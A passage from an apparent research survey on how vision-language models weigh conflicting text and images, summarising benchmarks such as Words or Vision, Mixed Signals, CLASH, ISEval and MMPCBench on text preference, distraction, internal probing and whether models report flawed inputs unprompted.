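The role of the material also matters, because the preliminary note is about the current X-ray, and a careful reader would give less weight to an earlier X-ray. The closest match for the earlier X-ray is the earlier report, and text still had the stronger effect in that comparison. For example, GPT-5.5's accuracy over all 240 cases fell from 30.4 to 15.4 percent with the misleading report, but only to 29.2 percent with the wrong patient's X-ray. However, the report was still far easier for the model to read than the X-ray.

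A fair comparison would first give the model each misleading source separately. Suppose the report alone leads it to the planted finding 95 percent of the time and the X-ray alone 25 percent of the time. The report should then overturn more answers even if the model has no preference for text. The experimenters would need to make the report vaguer or the X-ray clearer until the two rates were equal, and then compare how often each overturned a correct answer.

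*When Modalities Conflict* (2025) takes a similar approach with artificial pictures and texts. The pictures get harder to read as the target shrinks or other objects cover it, and the texts get harder as they require more reasoning. The researchers first gave the model each input alone and measured its uncertainty by the entropy of its output, which is high when the model spreads probability over many answers. They then presented conflicting inputs and compared which one the model followed with the difference in uncertainty between the two.

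*Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) used 2,765 questions about documents, photographs and street scenes, each with a text and an image that supported different answers. The researchers degraded the text and the image separately. As the evidence became less reliable, the probability that a model gave the text's answer followed an S-shaped curve, which varied between models and question sets. A finding such as "the model followed the text 80 percent of the time" is therefore one point on a curve, and clearer images or vaguer texts would change the percentage.

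The inputs also have to be in the same order, or the experimenters have to test both orders. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) points out that many tests use a single layout, so an effect of position can look like a preference for text. It swaps the order of the evidence but keeps the instructions in place, because moving both would make their effects hard to separate.

According to *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026), the direction of a model's preference changes with the dataset, the order and the mix of evidence, so a "modality preference" is better seen as a product of the test than as a fixed trait of the model. This fits the difference between PhD's older models and V-FAT's newer ones only loosely, because the models changed along with the tests. It does limit the conclusions that *MC-CXR* can support. The ten models readily adopted a wrong finding named in a text,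 which is a real risk where software attaches old reports automatically, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would trust the text over an equally clear image.

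## Captions that contradict the picture

A user uploads a photograph of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat" and asks which animal it shows. A model that answers "a dog" has followed the picture rather than the caption, but it hasn't told the user that the caption is wrong. Following one input is therefore separate from being able to report the conflict, and most studies measure only one of the two. In nearly all of the experiments below, the researchers altered the text, and a model needs both the text and the image to notice the conflict.

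### The case for a preference for text

The usual answer to the first question is that models trust text too much. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* gives this as the general finding of earlier work on conflicting inputs. One of the studies behind it is by Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*. They collected 5,500 questions about photographs, scanned documents, mathematical figures and web pages, and paired each question with three kinds of text:

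- **Matching:** a description from which a reader could answer correctly without the image.
- **Corrupted:** a similar description that leads to a wrong answer.
- **Irrelevant:** a passage from Wikipedia.

GPT-4o wrote the matching and corrupted descriptions. For the web pages, the text was the page's code, and the corrupted version named the wrong brand, as a phishing site might. The prompt included a one-sentence warning that the text could contain errors.

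Each model answered from the image alone, from the text alone and from both. The researchers then took the cases where the two single-input answers differed and calculated

text preference ratio = answers matching the text-only answer / answers matching either single-input answer.

A ratio of 50 percent means a model followed each input equally often. The table gives the results with corrupted text for six of the ten models, all from 2024. All figures are percentages.

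| Model | Accuracy on photographs, image alone | Accuracy on photographs, corrupted text added | Ratio, photographs | Ratio, documents | Ratio, mathematics | Ratio, web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9 | 68.2 | 9.6 | 3.2 | 29.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 70.8 | 27.1 | 18.0 | 49.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5 | 50.8 | 29.2 | 37.4 | 70.2 | 3.0 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76.3 | 49.3 | 59.4 | 57.2 | 60.6 | 60.4 |
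| Claude Haiku | 50.1 | 25.5 | 82.7 | 47.7 | 77.4 | 6.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5 | 28.7 | 85.5 | 87.8 | 84.2 | 59.2 |

Deng and colleagues call the preference for text over images "blind faith in text". The phrase fits LLaVA-NeXT-7B, but Claude Sonnet lost no accuracy on photographs when the text contradicted them. The preference also varied within a single model. Qwen2-VL-7B followed the text in 3 percent of the web-page conflicts and 70 percent of the mathematical ones. These percentages can understate the loss of accuracy because they leave out answers that match neither input. On photographs, Qwen2-VL-7B's figure was only 29 percent, but its accuracy fell by 35 points.

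The descriptions were also easier to use than the pictures. GPT-4o answered 90.1 percent of the photograph questions correctly from a matching description alone and 78.4 percent from the photograph alone. Claude Sonnet and Molmo showed similar gaps. A model that relied on whichever source had usually given it more correct answers would have favoured the text and answered incorrectly whenever the text was corrupted.

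Several other factors changed the preference:

- **Instructions** had little effect. Qwen2-VL-7B's average ratio was 16.8 percent when the prompt said to focus on the text and 14.2 percent when it said to focus on the image.
- **Size** helped somewhat. With corrupted text, the ratio fell from 85.5 percent for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT to 74.4 percent for the 13-billion version and 67.6 percent for the 34-billion one.
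- **Order** mattered in Phi-3.5, the one model tested for it, which followed the text more often when the text came before the image.
- **Certainty** mattered too. Models tended to follow the text when they were confident in their text-only answer and unsure of their image-only answer, and the reverse.

Training had a much larger effect than instructions. After training on 1,000 examples that mixed the three kinds of text with ordinary questions, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy with corrupted text rose from 28.7 to 71.3 percent. Its accuracy with matching text fell from 92.3 to 87.6 percent, so the model also relied slightly less on good descriptions.

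Deng and colleagues suggest that the preference for text comes from an imbalance in training data. If a model trains on *N* text-only examples and *M* examples with images, their upper bound on its error contains a term proportional to *N*/(*N* + *M*) for image tasks and one proportional to *M*/(*N* + *M*) for text tasks. Developers use far more text than images, so the bound is looser for image tasks. But an upper bound doesn't determine the actual error, and every model in the study was trained mostly on text, including the ones that followed the picture.

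### Models that prefer the picture

Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025), in *Mixed Signals*, found strong preferences in both directions. They built five sets of conflicting inputs, 1,729 items in total, by changing the text according to a rule or by hand:

- **Graph connectivity:** a drawing of a network and a table of its links, with the question whether two points are connected.
- **Convexity:** the plot of a function and its formula, with every sign in the formula reversed.
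- **Roots:** a plot with the roots of a polynomial marked in red, and a formula with one root changed.
- **Science:** physics and chemistry questions with a figure and a description.
- **Spatial relations:** a photograph and a paragraph with one relation reversed, such as "above" to "below".

They tested five models from 2024. Counting only the items a model had answered correctly when the image and text agreed, they subtracted the percentage of answers that matched the text from the percentage that matched the image. The difference ranged from +56.8 for GPT-4o mini on roots to −74.4 for Qwen2-VL-72B on spatial relations. The table shows GPT-4o's preferences and its accuracy when given only one of the original inputs, in percent.

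| Task | Accuracy, text alone | Accuracy, image alone | Preference (+ image, − text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph connectivity | 92.9 | 96.0 | +52.3 |
| Convexity | 94.1 | 92.5 | −65.2 |
| Roots | 34.7 | 98.8 | +42.3 |
| Science | 92.9 | 84.8 | +19.1 |
| Spatial relations | 98.8 | 67.7 | +6.9 |

Difficulty also changed which input the models preferred. They mostly followed the formula for first-degree polynomials, whose single root is easy to calculate, and the plot for higher-degree ones. In networks with 32 or more links, most models relied entirely on the drawing. The researchers also asked each model which input would be easier to use for a given item, and the stronger models usually named the one they had followed.

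### Why the two studies disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from what the text contained. In *Words or Vision*, the description usually stated the answer in a plain sentence. In three of the five *Mixed Signals* tasks, the text was a table or formula that the model had to work through. GPT-4o read the marked roots off a plot almost perfectly but calculated them correctly from the formula only a third of the time, so the plot was its more reliable source.

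The spatial task most closely resembles *Words or Vision* because it includes a paragraph that states the answer. On this task, four of the five models preferred the text by 55 to 74 points. Qwen2-VL-72B judged 97.5 percent of the statements correctly from the original paragraph but only 30.6 percent from the photograph, so its preference for the text (−74.4) is weak evidence of a general bias toward text.

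Readability doesn't fully explain these preferences, however. GPT-4o was about equally accurate from either input on both connectivity and convexity, but it strongly preferred the drawing on one task and the formula on the other. On spatial relations, it was far more accurate from the text but slightly preferred the photograph.

*Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* offers a way to separate how clearly each input points to an answer from how much weight the vision-language model gives that kind of input. Suppose a sentence gives three units of evidence for "cat", a blurred photograph gives one unit for "dog", and the model counts visual evidence double. The total is three to two for "cat", so the model follows the text even though it favors images. With only two fitted parameters, this account predicted the models' choices for combinations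 of degraded text and images that the researchers had not used to fit it.

On this account, a text preference ratio reflects both how clearly the text and image present their evidence and how much the model favors text. The ratios in *Words or Vision* are still a useful warning about misleading captions, since real captions also tend to state things plainly. But they don't establish that the models would favor text over an equally clear image.

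### Text and pictures that have nothing to do with the question

A caption can also mislead a model without contradicting the picture. In *Moground*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied distraction, their term for when a model answers a question correctly from an image or text alone but gets it wrong when they add irrelevant material of the other kind. To measure this, they needed questions whose answer lies in only one input.

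An AI model wrote multiple-choice questions about captioned photographs, charts, paintings and medical scans. An AI model then answered each question from the image alone, from the caption alone and from both. A question about the image was kept only if the model answered it correctly from the image and from both, but incorrectly from the caption. For questions about the caption, the roles of image and caption were reversed. This filter removed 74.5 percent of the candidates. Two people checked 250 of the remaining questions and judged that about 97 percent met the requirement.

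Across seven open models, an irrelevant caption overturned between 3.4 percent (InternVL3-8B) and 13.6 percent (LLaVA-1.5-7B) of the answers a model had got right from the image. Replacing the caption with unrelated text of the same length always lowered the rate, so the effect came from what the caption said. Irrelevant images almost never overturned an answer based on a caption, but the caption questions were so easy that every model answered at least 99 percent of them correctly. The difference therefore isn't evidence that the models prefer text.

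The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with 4,757 harder items from two existing tests. Now irrelevant text did more harm than irrelevant images in only two models, both versions of Qwen2.5-VL. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, irrelevant text overturned 5.3 percent of answers and irrelevant images 8.8 percent. The more easily distracted side was generally the one on which the model was weaker to begin with. Across 70 combinations of model, subject and input, the results followed a single line fairly closely (a correlation of −0.90):

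distraction rate ≈ 27 − 0.26 × accuracy from the relevant input alone, with both in percent.

A model with 90 percent accuracy should therefore lose about 4 percent of its correct answers, and one with 60 percent accuracy about 11 percent. Making the images harder to read by shrinking them moved each model along nearly the same line. This supports the view that a model's preference for one input over another largely reflects how well it reads each one.

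Zhou and colleagues also tested two closed models from 2026 with 125 captions written by a person. The captions had no bearing on the questions but were meant to tempt a reader towards a wrong option. They overturned 9.1 percent of Gemini 3.5 Flash's correct answers and 11.7 percent of Claude Sonnet 5's, compared with an average of 27.4 percent for the older open models.

Telling the open models that the caption might be irrelevant didn't help, and asking them to reason step by step made distraction more common on all three question sets. Training on the filtered questions reduced distraction by 29 to 51 percent, depending on the set, and lowered accuracy on general tests by an average of 0.1 points.

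### What happens inside the model

When a model gives a wrong answer about a miscaptioned picture, it may have failed to detect the conflict, or detected it and still answered incorrectly. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, tried to distinguish these cases by examining the internal vectors of four 7-billion-parameter models: LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision.

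Researchers paired labeled pictures from five collections with false captions, such as a picture of a dog with "A photo of a cat", and asked models either what was in the image or what the caption said. Each question offered five options, including the picture's true label and the caption's false one. Because each question specified which input to report, it had a correct answer despite the conflict, and the model needed only that input to answer.

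The researchers first measured each model's accuracy with only the picture or only the caption. Adding the conflicting input lowered accuracy for almost every model and dataset, and in most of the new errors the model gave the label from the input it wasn't asked about. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy when asked about the caption than when asked about the picture, which means they tended to report the picture instead. Qwen2.5-VL did both tasks well on some datasets but reported the picture correctly in only 34.5 percent of cases on CIFAR-10, perhaps partly because those pictures are just 32 pixels on a side.

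The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read a particular fact from a model's internal vectors. After the early layers, probes could recover both the picture's label and the caption's label with very high accuracy, whichever one the question asked for. Other probes could tell whether the picture and caption agreed. Their accuracy rose through the layers and came close to 100 percent near the end on four of the five collections. In the middle layers, it stayed high for kinds of object that the probe had not seen in training, so the probe hadn't only memorized which labels go together.

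Even models that often answered from the wrong input therefore encoded information about the conflict. As the researchers acknowledge, a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses this information. But it makes it unlikely that the errors occurred because the models failed to encode the conflict, at least for simple objects in clear categories.

The errors did track how the model organized its vectors. Hua and colleagues grouped the vectors by similarity and checked whether the groups matched the picture labels or the caption labels. On a collection where Qwen2.5-VL did well, the grouping followed whichever input the question asked about. On CIFAR-100, where it did badly on pictures, the grouping followed the captions regardless of the question. Across all models, collections and questions, accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with how strongly the final layer favored the requested input.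 A strong correlation is expected there because the model computes its answer directly from the final layer.

To find out which components cause the behavior, the researchers changed the output of one attention head at a time in Qwen2.5-VL. In other models, disabling a few attention heads had largely stopped the repetition of a false count. The researchers found heads that promote the picture's label, heads that promote the caption's label, and "router" heads that promote whichever label the question asks for. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after they multiplied the output of one head of each kind by ten.

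| Change | Pascal VOC, asked about image | Pascal VOC, asked about caption | CIFAR-10, asked about image | CIFAR-10, asked about caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 86.0 | 34.5 | 98.3 |
| Router head amplified | 95.2 | 92.3 | 44.5 | 98.1 |
| Image head amplified | 96.3 | 55.0 | 47.5 | 90.5 |
| Caption head amplified | 73.5 | 96.3 | 24.8 | 99.3 |

The researchers picked these heads using Pascal VOC pictures, and the effects mostly carried over to the other collections. A single head can change how often the model reports the image rather than the caption by tens of points. Amplifying the image head is a poor general remedy because it damages answers about the caption. Using the router head avoids most of that damage, but the model still misreported more than half of the CIFAR-10 pictures.

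### Reporting the conflict when told to look for one

In *CLASH*, Popordanoska, Li and Blaschko (2025) tested whether models can report that a caption and a picture disagree. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to change one element in the captions of COCO photographs, either an object (a snowboarder becomes a skier) or an attribute (an orange kite becomes a blue one). They then asked the models about that element without mentioning any error. People checked all 1,289 test items, of which 655 had a false object and 634 a false attribute.

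In the multiple-choice version, the correct option was "Conflicting information – cannot answer". The other options were the picture's answer, the caption's answer and an unrelated answer. In the open-ended version, the model wrote its own reply. The paper describes this as spontaneous detection, but both prompts told the model what to answer if the image and description contradicted each other. The scores therefore don't show how often a model would mention the conflict without such an instruction.

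The table gives results, in percent, for nine of the models. The middle columns show which input the models followed in the multiple-choice version when they didn't report the conflict.

| Model | Reported conflict, multiple choice | Chose picture's answer | Chose caption's answer | Reported conflict, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.5 | 2.9 | 8.0 | 91.6 |
| GPT-5 | 86.8 | 1.1 | 10.7 | 81.2 |
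| InstructBLIP | 63.9 | 12.7 | 20.0 | not reported |
| InternVL 1.5 | 16.7 | 25.5 | 52.4 | 18.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 13.6 | 69.6 | 12.3 | 39.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 7.5 | 75.0 | 15.6 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.1 | 77.0 | 14.2 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 3.8 | 81.5 | 12.8 | 19.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.1 | 32.3 | 44.7 | 0.0 |

The two strongest models reported most conflicts, as instructed, but nearly all the others usually did not. In *FPCO-Dialog*, where it had no instruction to check, GPT-5 corrected fewer than 8 percent of the false descriptions. The two tests differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that GPT-5's failure to correct those descriptions had little to do with its ability to recognize what the images showed.

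Newer generations of Qwen models also followed the caption less often. Qwen2-VL-7B chose the picture's answer 45 percent of the time and the caption's 42 percent. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose them 71 and 18 percent of the time, and Qwen3-VL-30B 81 and 13 percent. "Blind faith in text" thus poorly describes the newer Qwen models on this test, although they were hardly any better at reporting the conflict.

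In the multiple-choice version, GPT-5 reported 97 percent of the conflicts about animals and 95 percent of those about colors, but only 76 percent of those about numbers. In a separate set of 271 captions with a false spatial relation, it reported 68 percent. Location was also the hardest kind of error in *FPCO-Dialog*, where a model could often answer the question without using the false location. That explanation doesn't apply to the 271 captions, because their questions ask about the location itself.

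The high scores are hard to interpret without false alarm rates. Popordanoska and colleagues also tested models with the original, correct captions, but they published those results for only seven open models, not for GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. InstructBLIP, which seemed the best open model by far, answered only 42.7 percent of questions correctly when the captions were correct, so some of its apparent skill probably came from choosing the "conflicting" option too readily.

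Training on about 15,000 examples, half with false captions and half with true ones, raised the share of conflicts that LLaVA-1.5-7B reported in the open-ended version from zero to 76.9 percent. Its accuracy on questions with true captions fell slightly, from 92.8 to 91.2 percent, so it raised false alarms on at most about 9 percent of them. When trained on the full 30,000 examples, including the ambiguous ones that automatic checks later removed, it detected only 51.8 percent of conflicts.

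The training lowered the model's accuracy on other tasks, from 60.8 to 43.9 percent on a test of questions that need general knowledge and from 59.0 to 44.6 percent on one about objects and their relations. The researchers recommend mixing conflict examples with ordinary training data, which is roughly what Deng and colleagues did at a much smaller scale.

### Contradictions in shop listings

A false color in a caption is a simple conflict. Tian, Si and colleagues (2025), in *CrossCheck-Bench*, wrote nearly 15,000 questions about online shopping material, where a contradiction may emerge only from several clues together. For example, a famous logo may appear on a product that the brand doesn't make. The 15 tasks form three levels:

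- **Perception:** one ability at a time, such as finding the main product or recognizing its brand.
- **Integration:** two or three abilities together, such as deciding whether two listings show the same product.
- **Reasoning:** several clues plus a rule, such as deciding whether a seller has hidden a brand name.

The seven abilities are locating an object, recognizing brands and text, comparing visual details, matching items across several images, judging whether a price is plausible, reading text in a given region, and applying rules. Averaging the published task scores by level gives these accuracies, in percent.

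| Model | Perception | Integration | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 92.8 | 94.7 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.1 | 85.2 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.0 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Seed-1.6 | 69.7 | 82.6 | 70.2 |
| InternVL3-78B | 69.6 | 79.6 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.3 | 78.7 | 62.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.7 | 66.4 | 59.3 |

Tian and colleagues report a consistent decline from the first level to the third. But all 13 models scored higher on integration than on perception, and two scored slightly higher on reasoning than on perception. The levels evidently don't get steadily harder, at least for current models. Human experts also scored highest on integration, the middle level.

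The reasoning tasks are still hard. In one, models answer yes or no to whether the images from a sales video hide a brand. Ten of the 13 models scored between 49.9 and 54.0 percent, close to chance if the answers were balanced. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 66.3 percent, compared with 82.1 percent for the experts.

The 13 models averaged 81.2 percent when they had to match products of the same style and 64.4 percent on a similar task that also involved judging prices, which gives some idea of where they fail. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on rules only from 49.1 to 50.8 percent. A two-stage method, in which the model answers with reasons and then answers again with the relevant parts of the image marked, reached 53.5 percent.

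Many of the questions in *CrossCheck-Bench* have little to do with text contradicting a picture. One shows a pair of boots and asks which of four prices is right, which mainly tests market knowledge. Every question asks directly for a judgment, so none of the tasks measures whether a model that notices a contradiction would mention it unprompted. The benchmark therefore mainly shows that models in 2025 were still well behind experts when a conflict depended on several facts, even when a specific question pointed to it.

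### Whether the two failures go together

*Mixed Signals* is the best source on this point because it measured both behaviors on the same tasks. Besides recording which input a model followed, Pezeshkpour and colleagues tried three ways of getting it to report a mismatch:

- **Direct instruction:** answer "Mismatch" if the text and image contradict each other.
- **Step by step:** solve the problem from the image, then from the text, and compare the results, all in one reply.
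- **Separate runs:** solve it from each input in a separate run, then compare the two answers in a third.

Half of the test items had conflicting inputs and half had matching ones. The paper reports accuracy (*A*) and F1 (*F*), and on a balanced test these determine the detection rate *d* and the false alarm rate *f*:

*d* = *F*(1 − *A*) / (1 − *F*) and *f* = *d* − (2*A* − 1).

The table applies these formulas to GPT-4o. The rates are approximate percentages.

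| Task | Preference (+ image, − text) | Direct instruction: detected | Direct instruction: false alarms | Separate runs: detected | Separate runs: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph connectivity | +52.3 | 41 | 5 | 79 | 16 |
| Convexity | −65.2 | 84 | 9 | 91 | 21 |
| Roots | +42.3 | 47 | 3 | 100 | 63 |
| Science | +19.1 | 68 | 11 | 80 | 21 |
| Spatial relations | +6.9 | 80 | 28 | 69 | 31 |

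GPT-4o's preference was strongest on convexity, where it usually followed the altered formula, and it was also best at reporting the conflict there. On spatial relations, Qwen2-VL-72B had the strongest preference for text in the study, but with step-by-step instructions it detected about 73 percent of the conflicts and raised false alarms on 12 percent of the matching pairs. Both models could find conflicts that they ignored in their ordinary answers.

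The ordinary prompt partly explains this. For convexity, it included instructions to use both inputs and answer "convex or concave", so the expected response was to follow one input. An answer in the requested format is weak evidence that a model missed the problem, as it is with leading questions that offer two options.

Qwen3-VL-30B chose the answer that matched the picture in 81 percent of the *CLASH* items and reported a conflict in only 4 percent, although the prompt offered that option. If the picture is right, the user gets a correct answer but no warning that the caption is false. The answer may also be wrong if the user has attached the wrong picture to a true caption.

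The two failures tend to occur together when a model can't read one of the inputs. Qwen2-VL-72B did no better than guessing on graph connectivity from either input alone, and none of the three methods raised its mismatch accuracy above 53 percent on a balanced test. Poor reading also produces false alarms. When GPT-4o's answers from separate runs on each input were compared, the comparison caught practically every conflict about roots but flagged about 63 percent of the matching pairs. GPT-4o got the roots wrong 65 percent of the time from the formula alone, so the comparison was picking up disagreements created by the model's own errors.

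## Detecting flaws without being asked to look for them

Several of the tests with contradictory captions gave the model a hint that something might be wrong. Popordanoska and colleagues, for instance, included "conflicting information" among the answer choices. People who attach the wrong chart or misremember a number give no such hint, because they don't know they've made a mistake. Unprompted detection means pointing out a flaw without being told to look for one, and prompted detection means pointing it out after being told to check. The rates of the two often differ widely.

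### Seven kinds of flawed question

In *Can Large Multimodal Models Actively Recognize Faulty Inputs?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured both rates with a test called ISEval. They took illustrated mathematics questions from two existing collections and had GPT-4o rewrite the text of each one to plant a flaw. People then checked the rewrites. Ten models answered each of the 2,100 questions twice, once as written and once with an added instruction to check for premise errors. Another model, o3, judged whether the answers pointed out the flaw.

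The table shows the seven kinds of flaw, with examples based on the instructions GPT-4o received. The percentages are averages over the ten models, calculated from the published results.

| Flaw | Example | Unprompted | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | The question includes a faulty working for the area of a garden path | 25.0 | 61.9 |
| Unclear reference | "One group of balls is removed", when there are two groups of different sizes | 6.7 | 39.9 |
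| Misused term | A square has a "radius" of 10 cm | 6.1 | 41.7 |
| Missing condition | A rectangle's proportions, without any length | 6.0 | 37.8 |
| Wording error | A car "travels for 60 m and 2 hours" | 5.0 | 38.3 |
| Conflicting conditions | A garden is 12 m long and also 14 m long | 3.7 | 22.6 |
| Irrelevant condition | A question about the price of pencils also mentions the price of pens | 3.0 | 32.5 |

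Models detected wrong calculations far more often than any other flaw. One likely reason is that a model that calculates the area itself gets a different number, so it encounters the error without looking for it.

The last row doesn't really belong in the table. Five pencils at $2 each cost $10 whatever the shop charges for pens, so a model that ignores the pens still answers correctly.

These are the results for six of the models, in percent.

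| Model | Unprompted | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.0 | 57.7 |
| Grok 3 | 15.1 | 58.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.4 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 5.9 | 19.3 |
| Aya-Vision-32B | 5.6 | 48.6 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 55.1 |

### What the gap shows

GPT-4o reported about twelve times as many flaws when told to check for them. It could evidently recognize roughly half of the flaws, so inability can't explain most of its failures to report them on the same questions without the instruction. No model was reliable even with the instruction, since the best one missed more than 40 percent of the flaws.

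The size of the gap is less certain, for two reasons. First, the judge, o3, used different criteria for the two conditions. It had to consider whether unprompted answers described the conflict "clearly and logically", but only whether prompted answers acknowledged it. Second, Yang and colleagues tested only flawed questions, so some of the improvement may just be a greater readiness to object, which an instruction to check for errors would encourage.

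ISEval can't show whether it matters if a flaw is in the image or the text, because the researchers altered only text. They classed four of the seven kinds of flaw as conflicts between text and image. When not asked to look for flaws, models detected these less often than the other three kinds (5.2 percent compared with 11.5 percent). But the difference comes entirely from wrong calculations, without which the rate for the other kinds falls to 4.8 percent. The classification is also loose, since it counts the square's "radius" as a conflict with the image, although it is wrong whatever the image shows.

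Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, found a similar gap with everyday requests. Their test, RUMS, pairs each of 654 pictures with an instruction that doesn't fit it. The instruction may mention an object that isn't there, refer to one of several objects without making clear which, depend on contradictory details in a screenshot, or ask for something impossible. The models first got only the picture and the instruction. In a second run, the researchers asked directly about the flaw, for example "Is the referenced entity in the task actually present in the scene?" The table gives the percentage of correct replies.

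| Flaw | Correct reply to the direct question | o3, unprompted | o3, asked directly | GPT-4o, unprompted | GPT-4o, asked directly | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, unprompted | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing object | No | 28.2 | 96.5 | 44.4 | 90.1 | 31.0 | 96.5 |
| Ambiguous reference | Yes | 37.8 | 97.6 | 37.0 | 95.1 | 42.7 | 18.3 |
| Contradictory details | Yes | 25.4 | 75.4 | 32.4 | 28.7 | 18.8 | 3.3 |
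| Impossible task | No | 41.8 | 78.5 | 31.6 | 89.8 | 10.8 | 75.9 |
| All | | 31.5 | 83.5 | 35.4 | 65.1 | 22.5 | 43.0 |

The correct answers in Yan and colleagues' test set are balanced between yes and no overall, but every instruction is flawed, so the correct answer appears to be the same for all questions about one kind of flaw. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did well where the answer was "no" and badly where it was "yes", which suggests that it mostly said no. A program that always said no would get about half of the questions right, slightly more than this model did. Favoring one answer can't explain o3's scores, which are high in all four rows.

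Asking GPT-4o directly about a flaw didn't always help. Asking about contradictions in a screenshot, such as a product title and a specification table that name different brands, didn't help at all, probably because GPT-4o failed to find the contradiction. When an object was missing, GPT-4o could usually find the problem but often didn't mention it unless asked.

Yan and colleagues also tried changing the instructions without naming the flaw. Telling the model to be cautious and to question the request where necessary raised the detection rates of o3 and GPT-4o by about 15 points each. Requiring a clarifying question worked much better, and 94.6 percent of o3's questions and 96.3 percent of GPT-4o's were about the hidden flaw. When asking was optional, o3 asked only 13.8 percent of the time. However, a model that must ask a question will also ask one when the request is clear, and RUMS has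 no clear requests on which to measure the effect of these unnecessary questions.

An instruction to check helps less with long documents. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning papers and had two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, write peer reviews. Alharbi altered only the text, for instance by changing a number in the abstract so it no longer matched the results. The models found 12.1 percent of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2 percent when told to cross-check numbers, tables and figures. An ordinary review request already invites criticism, so the 12.1 percent isn't a measure of fully unprompted detection.

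The models also found fewer errors when they received the papers' figures along with the text. With the ordinary request, Qwen2.5-VL's rate fell from 11 to 6 percent and Pixtral-Large's from 18 to 14 percent. Most of the errors contradicted other text, so the figures mainly added to the input. Only nine errors could be found from a figure alone, too few to tell much about how well the models check figures.

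### How MMPCBench makes and scores its flaws

*MMPCBench* (August 2026), from the same laboratory as ISEval, is a larger test of unprompted detection. Unlike ISEval, it includes altered images. The first part of this report used its categories as examples. Li and colleagues produced about 12,000 flawed versions of questions from five exam-style collections covering nine subjects, including mathematics, medicine and finance. AI models that had not written a given version checked that its flaw was of the intended kind and made the question unanswerable. This left 4,832 versions, which human annotators reduced to 3,146.

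The table lists the twelve subtypes, with the average detection rate of the 14 models in percent.

| Flaw | How the researchers made it | Altered input | Needed evidence | Inputs | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable request | A model rewrote the text to ask for something the picture can't show | Text | Text and image | 295 | 71.4 |
| Mismatched image | They swapped in an image from another subject | Image | Text and image | 300 | 56.9 |
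| Missing image | They removed every image | Image | Text, plus the absence of an image | 300 | 46.0 |
| Contradiction within the text | A model added a premise that conflicts with another | Text | Text alone | 290 | 39.0 |
| Contradiction between text and image | A model rewrote the text to conflict with the image | Text | Text and image | 284 | 30.7 |
| Missing instruction | They removed all the text | Text | The absence of text | 300 | 27.2 |
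| Unclear intent | A model deleted or truncated the task | Text | Text and image | 290 | 23.1 |
| Degraded image, medium | A program blurred, pixelated or warped important regions | Image | Text and image | 173 | 19.1 |
| Degraded image, light | The same, over a smaller area | Image | Text and image | 150 | 18.9 |
| Degraded image, severe | The same, over a larger area | Image | Text and image | 182 | 18.9 |
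| Ambiguity | A model made a reference to the image unclear | Text | Text and image | 294 | 15.7 |
| Contradiction between two images | An image editor made a second, conflicting version | Image | Both images and the text | 288 | 12.4 |

Li and colleagues score each response in three steps. Error detection accuracy (EDA) is the share of flawed inputs to which the model responded with an explicit statement that something was wrong. For those responses only, diagnostic precision (DP) measures from 0 to 2 how well the model identified the flaw, and strategic effectiveness (SE) measures from 0 to 2 how useful its correction, request for clarification or refusal was. The overall score is

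PCQ = EDA × (DP/2 + SE/2) / 2.

Proactive critique quality (PCQ) is the percentage of flaws a model detects, multiplied by the average of its explanation score (DP) and remedy score (SE) after each is halved. Qwen3-VL-235B detected 60.0 percent of the flaws, with a DP of 1.47 and an SE of 1.69, so its PCQ was 60.0 × (0.735 + 0.845) / 2 = 47.4, the highest of the 14 models. GPT-5.1 gave better explanations and remedies (1.79 and 1.95), but it detected only 31.7 percent of the flaws, so its PCQ was 29.6. On average, the models detected 33.2 percent of the flaws.

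Li and colleagues conclude that detection is the main bottleneck, partly because EDA and PCQ correlate at 0.97. A high correlation is likely anyway, since PCQ is EDA multiplied by a quality score that varies much less between models. The averages are better evidence. Models missed about two thirds of the flaws, but when they did object, their explanations and remedies earned most of the available points.

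A panel of GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 graded the responses, and a response counted as a detection if at least two of the three graded it as one. On detection, the panel matched the majority of human annotators for 88 percent of a 180-response sample. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.77, about as high as the agreement among the humans (0.79 on a related measure). Agreement was lower for diagnosis (75 percent) and strategy (73 percent). The sample covered twelve subtypes of flaw, with too few responses per subtype to show whether the panel was equally accurate on each.

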